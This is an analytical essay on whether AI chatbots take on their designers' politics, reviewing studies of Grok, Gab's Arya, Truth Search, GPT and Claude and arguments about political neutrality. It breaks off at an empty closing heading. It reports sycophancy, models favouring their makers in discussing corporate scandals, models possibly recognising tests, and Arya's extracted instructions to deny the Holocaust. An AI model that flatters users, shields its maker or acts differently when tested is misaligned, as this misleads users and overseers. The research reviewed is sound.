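# Whose values should an AI system embody when its designers openly hold political commitments?

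## What does it mean for an AI system to embody its designers' politics?

Hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, that will discuss politics with them. The designers of these chatbots, meaning the people and companies who decide how to train, instruct and test them, have political views, and some announce those views or a political purpose for the product. Conservatives have long complained that mainstream chatbots lean left, while critics of Grok, which is made by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), complain that it leans right. Both groups assume that designers pass their politics on to their chatbots.

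A system is value-laden when its design or answers depend on judgements about what is good, fair or important. Any chatbot that is asked about abortion law is value-laden in this sense, however it responds, because even declining to answer reflects a view about what a good answer is. Whether those values are its designers' depends on how the company builds it.

### One question on its way through a chatbot

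Suppose a user types: should the law allow abortion after twelve weeks?

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes how developers make the language model at the core of the chatbot. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word across enormous collections of text, and what it learns is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. At this stage, the model continues text more than it answers questions. If it is given a question about the capital of France, it may well continue with a question about the capital of Germany. If it is given the abortion question, it might produce another exam question or half of a forum argument. Developers make a political judgement when they choose which text to collect and which to throw out. A model trained mostly on medical journals would continue the abortion question quite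 differently from one trained mostly on sermons.

Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant by teaching it which answers its designers prefer. It usually begins with instruction tuning, in which designers train the model on prompts paired with good responses. Timoneda cites research in which 13,000 such pairs, or even 1,000, were enough for a model to follow instructions it had never seen. Somebody has to decide whether a good response to a contested question is to take a side, set out the arguments or decline to answer. Because the model generalises from so few examples, that decision can affect how it answers a question about abortion even if no example mentions abortion.

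Next, the designers train the chatbot using human ratings. The chatbot writes several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them. A separate "reward model" learns to predict the rankings, and the designers adjust the chatbot until its answers score well. If raters tend to rank answers that stress a woman's autonomy above answers that stress the life of the fetus, the chatbot will shift toward stressing autonomy. So it matters who the raters are and what they are told to reward.

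Anthropic, the maker of Claude, also rewards its models for answers that fit a set of written character traits. One of the traits in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) names abortion rights, gun control and immigration as subjects on which Claude should inform people without taking sides. Including abortion is itself a political judgement, because it treats abortion as a matter on which reasonable people disagree. Committed campaigners on either side may not accept that.

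Written rules guide much of how AI systems handle politics. OpenAI publishes a "Model Spec", and Anthropic has a "constitution" that it uses at several stages of training. In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones, and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Someone still has to decide which terms are neutral, and both "fetus" and "unborn child" sound loaded to some people.

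Once the model is trained, designers add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation starts. They can change the model's politics here by editing the prompt, without retraining. Arya, the chatbot of the far-right social network Gab, is a crude example. Gilbert reports in *Gab’s Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust* that prompts designed to expose Arya's instructions produced a list of beliefs for it to hold, including that the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated and that vaccines are bad. An instruction about abortion would work the same way. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI pledges never to use system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products. Designers must also decide who else may override the model's defaults. Anthropic lets businesses that build on Claude configure it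 to reflect their own values, so an anti-abortion charity and an abortion-rights group could get opposite answers from the same model.

The system also includes classifiers that block some requests before they reach the model, filters that alter answers before they reach the user, and often a web search that supplies sources. The people who set up the filter decide whether the abortion question counts as a request for legal information or for a political opinion, and those who set up the search influence which clinics, churches and newspapers the answer draws on.

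These outer layers can matter a great deal. Before the 2026 US midterms, the design studio Convovo and Tapan Parikh of Cornell University told Grok and an OpenAI model to name one candidate to vote for. Сизов (2026) reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* that the consumer apps declined, but the underlying models picked candidates when the researchers reached them through the developer interface. Web search also made a difference. Without it, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026).

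The resulting behaviour varies by company. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems and gave each simulated user a random political identity. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT mirrored every user's position, while Google's Gemma refused to take a position with any user. Developers disclose only part of what they do, so an outsider usually cannot tell which step produced a given behaviour.

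### What people declare

Gab openly declares a political and religious aim for its AI. Its founder Andrew Torba, whom the Blue Square Alliance describes as a self-proclaimed Christian nationalist, presents his *Parallel Polis Podcast* as reflections on building parallel systems "for the glory of God", and the Daily Dot quotes Gab using the same phrase about AI tools. Musk's declarations about Grok have been more piecemeal. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* recounts that in July 2025 Grok told a user that the biggest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation and disinformation. Musk named no party or programme, but he called the response idiotic and publicly promised to fix it by morning. The next day's version answered "sub-replacement fertility rates".

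When a scholar writes "I am a socialist" or "I vote conservative" in a paper about AI, by contrast, the statement describes the scholar and doesn't commit a product to anything. Academics call this a positionality statement, a passage in which authors disclose their identity or outlook because it may have shaped their work. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, give the usual reason for thinking so, citing critical scholars such as Donna Haraway and Sandra Harding for the view that researchers cannot escape having some agenda because they are part of the social world they study. If so, readers can at least use the disclosure to decide where to look for the agenda's effects.

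Most large developers promise neutrality. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) opens by stating that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". Anthropic promises even-handedness, by which it means treating opposing viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Such a promise is still a political commitment, and people can dispute its content. OpenAI counts an unjustified refusal to discuss politics as one of five forms of bias, so a chatbot that turned away every question about abortion could count as biased even though it favoured no side. Brookings calls true neutrality unattainable, partly because a moderate position is also a political position. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias. Both companies have built tests of their own promises, and those tests rely on the companies' own definitions.

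### Belief, behaviour and rightness

On December 1, 2026, US Vice President JD Vance spoke at Samford University in Alabama. According to Molloy (2026), in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, Vance warned that the people building AI will push their politics into every answer. Molloy replies that Vance may be exempting Musk, the one builder people have caught doing this. Arguments like this one tend to treat three claims as one: that designers hold certain beliefs, that their system behaves in a certain way, and that the system's values are wrong.

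The evidence for the claim about the designers' beliefs is what they say in public, whom they fund, and what they write to each other. Testing a chatbot adds little, because a system can lean left even if nobody who built it does.

A political slant is a measured tendency of a system's answers to favour one side. To establish one, testers need to ask many questions repeatedly and state which version they tested and how they accessed it, because an app and the model beneath it can behave quite differently. An engineer's donation record is a reason to run the test, but it cannot replace the result.

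Whether the values are right is a moral and political question. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* calls this the normative part of the alignment problem (the problem of getting AI systems to act as they should), meaning the question of which values or principles, if any, people ought to encode. Answering it requires argument about both abortion itself and who is entitled to settle such questions for millions of users. Making models more capable does not remove the need for that argument, and OpenAI accepts that intelligence alone does not determine which ethical trade-offs to make.

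If a chatbot favours legal abortion in nine out of ten test answers, someone who regards abortion as a basic right may see nothing to correct, while someone who regards it as killing will find the result scandalous. Both can still agree on how often the chatbot favoured legal abortion. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) uses "stances" instead of "bias" for a model's political positions, because people often take "bias" to mean something that needs correcting.

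The word "embody" covers both belief and behaviour. On one account in the philosophy of technology, a system embodies a value only if its designers built it for that value and it serves the value when properly used. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) treats it as enough that the system's decision model causes it to make choices that reliably uphold the value. A chatbot with a consistent but unintended political slant therefore embodies political values on the second account but not on the first. The slant alone does not show, on either account, that the values came from the designers.

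### Slant nobody planned, and plans that fail

Accidental slant seems to be common, and much of it probably starts in the training text. Ceron and colleagues sampled the non-overlapping training collections of three families of open models and used other language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most documents were neutral. In OLMo 3's main training collection, 3.84 percent leaned left and 2.17 percent leaned right. Across all the datasets, left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones. In validation, the labelling method missed more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, so the true gap may be larger.

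The researchers then gave the models 239 policy statements from European voting-advice websites, each thousands of times in varied wordings, and compared the models' stances with those in the training data. The correlation across eight policy issues was 0.88, and it was already present in most of the models before post-training. Eight issues are not many, and a correlation does not prove that the text caused the stances. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that slant arises only when designers add it during post-training.

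People who rate a model's answers tend to prefer answers that match their own views, so models learn sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. A sycophantic chatbot can sound pro-choice to one user and pro-life to the next, even if nobody planned either answer. OpenAI says that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with its Model Spec, and that a model may give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave wrongly in new situations.

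Deliberate attempts to give an AI system a political leaning can fail. Truth Search, the chatbot on Donald Trump's platform Truth Social, scored on the left in both political quizzes that Brookings gave it, even though it cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative. It runs on the search engine Perplexity, and its makers seem to have changed little besides the sources. Brookings found that Gab had succeeded with Arya, and that Musk's changes to Grok had worked on one quiz but not the other.

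Models also fall short of promises of neutrality. *SpecEval* (2025) tested how well 16 models from six developers followed their makers' written rules. The best, an Anthropic model, averaged 84 percent, and OpenAI's best averaged 79 percent, with lower scores on some key rules, including the one against political manipulation. Those models are now old, but Timoneda's 2026 experiment found something similar in a newer one. One of Claude's intended traits is to keep its opinions on abortion to itself, but when asked about abortion, it took a position with strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time and almost never with anyone else.

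A chatbot that shares its designers' politics did not necessarily get them from its designers. Mainstream chatbots have mostly scored left of centre in tests, and their designers may lean left too. But the training text also leans left, so we would expect the same slant whatever the designers' politics. A company like Gab offers a clearer test of whether designers can get their own politics into a system, because it pushes against the lean of the text.

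## Do systems take on the politics their designers announce?

Few companies openly build a chatbot to serve one side of politics. The best-known cases are Gab's Arya, Truth Search, and Grok, which xAI's leaders presented as an alternative to "woke" assistants. The politics announced for these products haven't reliably carried over into their answers. Arya mostly answers like a conservative, Truth Search doesn't, and tests of Grok have had conflicting results.

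### Three chatbots with a conservative aim

In late 2025 Brookings gave two political quizzes to these three chatbots and to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. The Political Compass Test asks people how far they agree with 62 statements and gives them an economic score and a social score. The Pew Research Center's Political Typology Quiz uses 16 questions to sort people into groups that range from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". The researchers asked each question three times in separate chats and entered the most frequent answer.

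Gab's Arya came out as a "faith and flag conservative" and was the most conservative of the seven chatbots on both axes of the Political Compass. It rated Democrats 20 out of 100 and Republicans 70, while nearly every other chatbot gave both parties 50 or declined. But Gab's work was clumsy. Arya's answers varied between repeats on 42.5 percent of the questions, and it sometimes scrambled the options, as in "agreeStrongly". The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a Washington Post test in which both Arya and Grok leaned left more often than not, so Arya may be less reliably conservative than the quizzes suggest.

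Truth Search fell into Pew's "outsider left" group. Brookings attributes the difference between Truth Search and Arya to fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on selected examples. Arya's answers showed clear signs of fine-tuning, while Truth Search's showed almost none.

Grok scored clearly further right on the Political Compass than in an earlier test, yet Pew's quiz placed it among "establishment liberals". Brookings also cites a New York Times comparison of Grok's May and July 2025 versions, in which the answers moved right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy.

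Quizzes like these are a poor match for how people use chatbots, as Brookings accepts. People rarely ask a chatbot to choose from a fixed set of answers to a question about globalisation.

### Models from different parts of the world

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, used a more natural task. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, using plain prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". In a new conversation, they showed each model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". They tested each model in up to six languages, the official languages of the United Nations. They also tagged each person with causes he or she supported or opposed, so they could measure how positively a model described, say, environmentalists.

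The models differed by region, mostly as one would guess. Western models were relatively favourable towards people associated with equality, minority groups and human rights, while models from Arabic-speaking countries were relatively unfavourable towards them. American models writing in English were much more favourable towards Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models writing in Chinese were. The Chinese models were more favourable towards Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. The announced aim of Teuken, a German model, was to reflect European values better than models centred on English. In French and Spanish, it was a progressive outlier.

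Among the American models, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to progressive figures. Grok 1.5 was at the opposite end and more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Those results fit the two companies' reputations. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini, which is not how most people would group those companies politically.

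The paper's title goes further than its design can support. The researchers measured the models' descriptions but inferred the creators' ideology from country and reputation, and they did not try to identify causes. The work has since appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence*. In Dolan (2026), *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, the study's co-author Tijl De Bie says that the effects may be fairly small in isolation but could matter given how widely people use these models.

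The developer's country may matter less for ordinary domestic policy. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models from five countries a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament. The models clustered left of the parliament's centre, and the developer's country made no detectable difference. Chinese and American companies could plausibly agree about a Swiss minimum wage but disagree about Hong Kong.

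### Grok in 2026

Timoneda tested whether systems treat users differently according to their politics. Each scripted user revealed a view over seven messages, then asked a direct question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a straight answer. Timoneda registered the plan in advance and ran 50 conversations for every combination of system, topic and user identity. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic judged the answers. If an answer took a position on abortion, they scored it from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). They recorded refusals separately. A human coder checked 700 of the judgements, and the coder's judgements correlated with the models' at 0.74.

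The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and pineapple on pizza. All six systems adapted to the user's opinion on pizza. Timoneda concludes that when a system doesn't adapt to the user's view on abortion, the reason is a policy, since the system is evidently able to adapt.

Timoneda sorts the behaviour into five types:

- An *engager* answers most users and shifts its answer towards each one. GPT did this on abortion.
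- An *abstainer* declines to take a position with anyone, as Gemma did on abortion.
- A *selective abstainer* answers some users and not others, depending on their views. Claude did this on abortion when it took positions mainly with strong conservatives.
- A *conditional engager* usually declines, but shifts towards the user when it does answer. On abortion this was true of Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral.
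- A *fixed-position* system gives nearly everyone the same answer, as most of the systems did on climate change.

Grok 4.3 took no position in 85 percent of its abortion answers. When it did take one, its answers averaged about 4 with strongly liberal users, near the middle of the scale, and almost 0 with strongly conservative users, close to their own position. It was the only system whose answers on gun control varied with what the user had earlier said about abortion. On Catalan independence, it leaned towards keeping Spain together, the position of Spanish conservatives, whichever side the user was on.

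Timoneda had put the same abortion script to Grok 3 in February 2026. When pressed, that version went along with both sides, averaging 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. By July, Grok 4.3 no longer went along with liberals, and its average with strongly liberal users stayed below 5 at every turn. If each refusal counts as a neutral 5, the two versions average 5.10 and 4.72, so an ordinary bias score would show little of the change. This comparison was not part of the registered plan and used a single AI judge. Timoneda notes that the change fits Musk's public statements, but that outsiders cannot observe whether xAI intended it.

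Grok also differed from the other models in a Swedish study of political writing tasks. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) took 97 proposals from Swedish voting-advice websites before the September 2026 election and added ten of their own. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and opinion pieces, and with neutral, positive and negative wordings. Six models produced about 148,000 texts. Another model classified each text, and the researchers scored it from +2 (wholly for the proposal) to −2 (wholly against).

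With neutral wording, Grok 4.3 differed most from the others on migration, crime and gender:

| Proposal | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Make health and education staff report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Allow deportation of dual citizens | +1.55 | +0.68 |
| Imprison children | +1.40 | +0.63 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |

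Some of this may come from Grok's general readiness to argue for the proposals it is given. On 50 of the 107 proposals, most of its texts were wholly in favour, a higher count than for any other model. The "neutral" wording also encouraged support, since the researchers' example asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. But a habit of agreeing would also have made Grok more favourable to a third legal gender, and it was much less favourable to that than its rivals were. Grok took the conservative side on both gender proposals, which point in opposite political directions.

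Even so, Grok did not support a particular party. The Social Democrats were numerically closest to all six models, though the centre-right Moderates were almost as close to Grok, and none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. The researchers had also not finished checking the classifier against human coders. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), co-author Moa Johansson connects Grok's texts with Musk's stated wish to bring the model closer to his own views. That interpretation is reasonable, but the study measured only the texts.

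### Why tests of Grok disagree

Other tests put Grok on the left. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Grok ranked as the most left-wing on contentious questions among the major models released by late summer 2025. Rozado's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) combined four measures: how closely a model's language resembled that of each party in the US Congress, the leaning of its policy recommendations, its tone about 290 public figures, and its results on three political quizzes. An early version of Grok scored moderately left of centre, though it was the second least slanted of 20 chatbots.

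| Source | Version of Grok | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyl and colleagues | 1.5 | Describe political figures | Opposite end from Gemini |
| Rozado | Beta | Four combined measures | Moderately left, less so than most rivals |
| Free Systems | Released by late summer 2025 | Contentious questions | Most left-wing |
| Brookings | Late 2025 | Two quizzes | Shifted right on one, left of centre on the other |
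| Barmettler | 4.20 | Vote on 48 Swiss referendums | No to 45 of them |
| Timoneda | 4.3 | Conversations about abortion | Goes along with conservatives only |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | 4.3 | Swedish writing tasks | Right of rivals on migration, crime and gender |

Some of these results are compatible. A chatbot can be to the right of its rivals and still be left of centre, because nearly all of them are left of centre too. Conflicting headlines about whether Grok is conservative or liberal may just reflect different points of comparison.

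The task also makes a large difference. Barmettler gave models the official summaries of real Swiss referendums and told them to answer only yes or no. Grok 4.20 voted no on 91 percent of the progressive proposals and 94 percent of the conservative ones, which looks more like resistance to change than a left or right leaning. A slightly later version of Grok argued in favour more often than any rival when given essays to write in Sweden. The other models agreed most with left-wing parties on the Swiss questionnaire, but most of them agreed more with centrist parties on the referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict the direction of its votes.

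Versions also change quickly. Grok 1.5 predates Musk's intervention of July 2025, and Timoneda found a large change over five months in 2026. Even a sound result from early 2025 may not apply to the Grok that people use now.

The same answer can count as moderate in Sweden and left-wing in the United States, because Sweden's political centre is further left on tax and welfare, and the Social Democrats are a large mainstream party there. Language can also change the answer itself. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models write for, against and neutrally about 14 topics in 16 languages, and measured where each model's neutral passages fell between its passages for and against. Language, mostly in combination with topic, accounted for 62 percent of the systematic variation, and the choice of model for only 12 percent.

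The answers are even less stable than that suggests, because 88 percent of the variation came from differences within a single model, language and topic, largely from how the researchers worded the request. Their measure does not show which side is left or right, and all the models received the same translations, so quirks of translation could explain part of the language effect. Still, Grok's Swedish essays are not a reliable guide to what it would write in English.

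I would give the most weight to the 2026 results.

Two teams tested recent versions of Grok using different tasks, languages and scoring methods, and both found it to the right of other models on contested social questions.

### Companies that promise neutrality

The evidence is mixed for companies that say they aim for neutrality. On abortion, Timoneda found that GPT's answers averaged 8.4 with strongly liberal users and 4.8 with strongly conservative ones, where higher scores favour legal abortion. GPT moved towards both groups, but liberals got an answer close to their own view while conservatives got a compromise. With users who had revealed nothing, it averaged 6.8, which is somewhat on the side of legal abortion and falls short of the neutrality OpenAI promised.

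Companies also have interests they don't announce. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models play down their makers' controversies. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and had 21 models, three from each company, discuss them in response to 25 kinds of prompt. In one case, they showed Grok 4.3 a blog post about Grok consulting Musk's posts before answering questions about Israel and Gaza, and asked how a user should change their dealings with xAI. Grok recommended no change and called the episode "a transient reasoning quirk".

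A single favourable answer is weak evidence of favouritism, because some models are more favourable about every company and some scandals are worse than others. Finke and Casper estimated how much more favourably each company's models treated stories about that company, after allowing for the model, story, prompt and judge. A score of 0 means no favouritism, and a score of 1 would mean that the models were wholly favourable about their own company and wholly unfavourable about the others. xAI scored 0.15, DeepSeek 0.08, Anthropic 0.05 and OpenAI 0.04, and all four scores were statistically significant. Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no detectable favouritism.

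Companies' public promises poorly predicted how their models behaved in these tests. OpenAI's rules forbid its models to steer users towards an agenda, but its models still showed some favouritism. Finke and Casper found no public statement by Google or Alibaba about manipulation or conflicts of interest in their models, yet those models showed no favouritism. For the four companies whose models showed clear favouritism, the newest models were the least partial. That could be real progress, or the newer models may be better at recognising when they are being tested.

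### What causes the match?

Designers can give a model a political leaning. Rozado tested two experimental models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, which had received extra training on politically skewed text. Each came out on its intended side on all four measures, and both were further from the centre than any ordinary chatbot. He describes this kind of fine-tuning as relatively cheap. So a company that wants a conservative chatbot can have one, and the leftward slant of mainstream chatbots is not technically necessary. But the experiment cannot show that any particular company trained its chatbot to have a political leaning.

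The evidence for Grok is more direct. Musk promised a change, and the answer changed the next day. Finke and Casper also cite a statement by Igor Babuschkin, xAI's head of engineering, about a system prompt change that targeted sources saying Musk or Trump spread misinformation. These cases tie particular interventions to particular behaviour, but they don't explain everything Grok does. Nobody outside xAI knows what produced the shift on abortion between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3.

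In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven small open models before and after post-training to find the stage at which national leanings appear. They described clashes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. Before post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had no significant leaning for or against China. Afterwards it favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. Six of the seven models shifted in the direction expected from their maker's country or region, which for the three Western models meant against China.

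Six out of seven could still be luck (p = 0.125 on a simple count), and only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China. The title also goes too far in ruling out the data. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a model may have leanings before post-training that a forced choice fails to bring out. Ceron and colleagues found that most of their models already had policy stances before post-training. Rozado's results suggest how both findings could be right. His models without post-training scored near the centre on quizzes, but his other three measures picked up a mild leftward lean. He suspects that such models' leanings are hard to measure because their answers are often incoherent. Post-training may therefore strengthen a faint lean or replace it.

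Even when post-training clearly created a leaning, the designers may not share it. Timoneda points out that Chinese rules require AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values". An engineer in Beijing would have to follow those rules even if they privately admired the Hong Kong opposition.

The slant that mainstream chatbots share has plausible explanations other than their designers' politics. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites several studies that attribute it to training text and training on ratings rather than political intent. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) suggests that aligned models may drift left inadvertently. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) points to news and academic writing, which may lean liberal and which also carries an expert consensus that coincides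 with progressive positions on some issues. For example, a model that repeats what most climate scientists say will sound left-wing in a country where the right disputes it.

Some evidence about Grok suggests that systems don't always take on the politics their designers announce. Hvylya's *Musk tried to build an anti-woke AI* reports a study in which Grok's fact-checks roughly matched those of professionals and labelled Republicans' posts as misinformation more often than Democrats'. Krugman's *The Road to MechaHitler* argues that the only way to move Grok right was to get it to accept conspiracy theories.

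The 2026 results count against that stronger claim. Whether to deport dual citizens or recognise a third gender depends heavily on values, and Grok could take conservative positions on both in Sweden without denying any established fact. Climate change is a harder case for xAI. Timoneda scored answers about it from 0 to 10, where 10 matched the scientific consensus that warming is serious and caused by humans. Grok averaged 9.6 with users who had not revealed their views and 6.8 with strong sceptics. Its default answer seems to follow expert consensus, but it can move away from that consensus when the user is sceptical.

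Training text and deference to experts can explain why most chatbots lean the same way. They are much weaker explanations of why one chatbot differs from the rest, because all the large developers train on broadly similar text that includes the same experts. The maker's choices explain those differences better, though the maker may not have intended the result. Finke and Casper make this point about corporate favouritism, which a company might train into a model deliberately or cause by accident through text its employees wrote, and which a model might also develop without either influence.

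### How well an announced aim predicts behaviour

A designer's announced aim predicts moderately well how a system will differ from its rivals. Of the six developers Timoneda studied, only xAI had announced a partisan aim, so Timoneda expected Grok to accommodate conservatives more than liberals, and on abortion it did. An announced aim predicts a system's overall politics much less well. Musk's statements gave no reason to expect Grok to come out as an "establishment liberal", or to vote against conservative and progressive proposals alike.

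How a company modified its model is probably a better guide to the model's politics than what the company announced. Gab and the makers of Truth Search had similar aims, but only the chatbot with clear signs of fine-tuning shifted politically. However, this comparison covers just two products, and all the openly partisan commercial chatbots in these studies have conservative makers.

The answer also depends on which announcement counts as the designers' aim. xAI describes Grok as "politically neutral", while Musk has said he wants it closer to his own views. On contested social questions in 2026, Musk's remarks predicted Grok's answers better than xAI's description did.

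## May designers build in the politics they openly hold?

Gab's work on Arya suggests that designers can push a chatbot towards their own politics, but not that they are entitled to. Some writers on both the left and the right say they are, and they make similar arguments.

### The argument that good training leads left

Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Stuttgart makes the boldest case in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*. He starts from three aims that developers commonly set for a model: it should be helpful, harmless and honest. Put as numbered steps, his argument runs roughly like this:

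1. Developers ought to train models to be harmless and honest.
2. Training for harmlessness requires a view of what is harmful. In practice, developers write rules against hate speech, harassment and exclusion. These rules express inclusion and non-discrimination, which are central to progressive ethics.
3. Training for honesty requires deference to the best evidence. That puts a model at odds with people who reject climate science or vaccines, and such people are more common on the far right.
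4. A harmless and honest model will therefore lean left.
5. So a left slant is a predictable result of good training, and researchers who call it a defect are in effect arguing against alignment.

The step about honesty is the most secure. Hagendorff cites work by Fulay and colleagues in which making models more truthful about factual questions also moved them left. It would be perverse to fix that by making them less accurate. But honesty only covers questions with factual answers. Evidence can show how far a carbon tax would cut emissions, but how much cheap petrol people should give up in return depends on values.

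The rest of the argument depends on harmlessness. But telling a model to avoid harm gives it no position on abortion until someone decides who can suffer harm, which is what the two sides disagree about. If a fetus is a person with a right to life, abortion does it the gravest possible harm. If it isn't, banning abortion harms women without good reason. Campaigners on both sides can therefore want a harmless chatbot.

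The same goes for free speech, which Hagendorff lists among the values that conservatives favour and aligned models neglect. But people who defend free speech usually think that censorship does harm too. Avoiding harm doesn't lean left if "harm" means only what nearly everyone calls harm, such as violence. It leans left only when somebody puts progressive politics into the definition by adding the harms that progressives stress.

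Hagendorff partly concedes this. He says the values behind harmlessness may come from a human-rights consensus about dignity and safety that liberal democracies aspire to. If conservatives share that consensus, its values aren't especially left-wing. He also grants that a conservative framework might add loyalty, authority and sanctity, and that the big developers don't instruct their models to honour tradition. He answers that current alignment work doesn't consider those values. That describes what developers have chosen so far, but it doesn't show that they had to choose it.

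A model can also avoid the slant on a given question. In Timoneda's tests, Google's Gemma declined to take a position on abortion with any user, and it's hard to see how that made it less harmless or honest than GPT, which did take positions.

Even the label "left" depends on the observer's own politics. Kronlund-Drouault (2024), in *Propaganda is All You Need*, offers a Marxist reading in which mainstream models express the "dominant ideology" of capitalist society because the companies that train them protect their class interests. He admits that this reading doesn't explain conflicts over gender. He also trained GPT-2, a small early model, on Trotskyist texts and measured how far apart it placed certain words. "Fascism" and "capitalism" moved much closer together, while "communism" and "authoritarianism" moved apart. He picked the word pairs by hand, so the result only illustrates how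 the politics of training text can change which concepts a model treats as similar, and presumably what it treats as harmful.

### Personality and policy

Hagendorff cites research on people and governments to argue that the left-wing lean is also a good thing. In some of these studies, liberals scored higher on openness and reflective thinking, and conservatives scored higher on Machiavellianism, a tendency to be cynical and manipulative. Other studies link left-leaning governments with lower military spending, less inequality and, in the United States, longer lives. He hedges some of these claims, writing that several of the personality findings hold "on average" and that the evidence only "tentatively" ties Republican dominance to higher carbon emissions.

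Even if they are all sound, these findings support the argument only weakly. The personality studies describe the people who hold certain views, and the temperament of a view's supporters is little evidence of whether the view is right, since an open-minded person can be wrong about rent control. The findings about governments are more relevant but harder to interpret. American states with liberal governments differ from other states in wealth and much else, so policy may explain only part of the difference in life expectancy.

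The choice of outcomes is a bigger problem. Hagendorff counts lower military spending and higher school spending in the left's favour. A conservative might think the first weakens deterrence and the second costs taxpayers more. The list also leaves out crime, economic growth and stable families, which conservatives tend to stress. Someone who started from those outcomes might be able to make much the same argument in favour of the right.

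The findings are also too specific for this purpose. Evidence that public health spending lengthens lives is a reason to favour that spending, but it doesn't help decide what a chatbot should say about a third legal gender.

### The argument that designers have to pick a side

In *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation*, Dunivin, Han and Bollenbocher (2026) hold that people with rival political stances disagree about what harm is, and that designers therefore have to choose a stance. Hagendorff's argument depends on nearly the opposite premise, that harm is a fairly settled idea.

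Dunivin and colleagues study how a chatbot should handle identity, such as a person's gender or culture. For example, a parent may ask about a child who might have ADHD or autism. Gender affects how children show distress and how teachers and doctors interpret it. A chatbot that ignores gender may repeat a pattern in which some children go undiagnosed, which the researchers call harm by omission. But taking gender into account may lead the chatbot to stereotype the child, which they call harm by invocation. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other, and designers have no neutral setting to choose.

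One of their experiments shows that models do learn associations with gender. They asked GPT-4o to guess whether a man or a woman had written an angry review of a doctor. When the prompt didn't mention emotion, the model nearly always guessed a woman and was right 53 percent of the time. When the prompt suggested considering emotional expression and style, its accuracy rose to 62 percent, and to 70 percent among the answers that cited such cues. It improved by relying on generalisations about how men and women express anger, and people would disagree about whether that is competence or prejudice.

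Dunivin and colleagues conclude that designers should commit to an explicit stance, whether progressive or conservative, libertarian or egalitarian, and then make the system consistent with it and open to challenge. They direct part of their argument at engineers who regard all this as "woke nonsense". A model that drafts business emails for people in Japan, Iran and Italy has to account for local manners, so even an engineer with no interest in social justice has to decide how the model will treat culture.

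Somebody has to decide which values an AI system embodies, but it doesn't follow that designers may decide by their own politics. A judge has to interpret the law, but that doesn't entitle her to rule for her own party. Many of these decisions also need less political judgment than that argument suggests. Conservative and progressive parents both want the right diagnosis for their child, so designers could make many of their choices by checking which approach gets more diagnoses right. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, accept that true neutrality is out of reach but still think developers can approximate it. Even if nobody can fully meet the ideal of neutrality, it can still rule out the worst departures from it.

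The two academic arguments also conflict. Hagendorff's argument requires that harmlessness alone can make a model lean left, but it can't if political stances define harm differently, as Dunivin and colleagues say.

### The conservative counterpart

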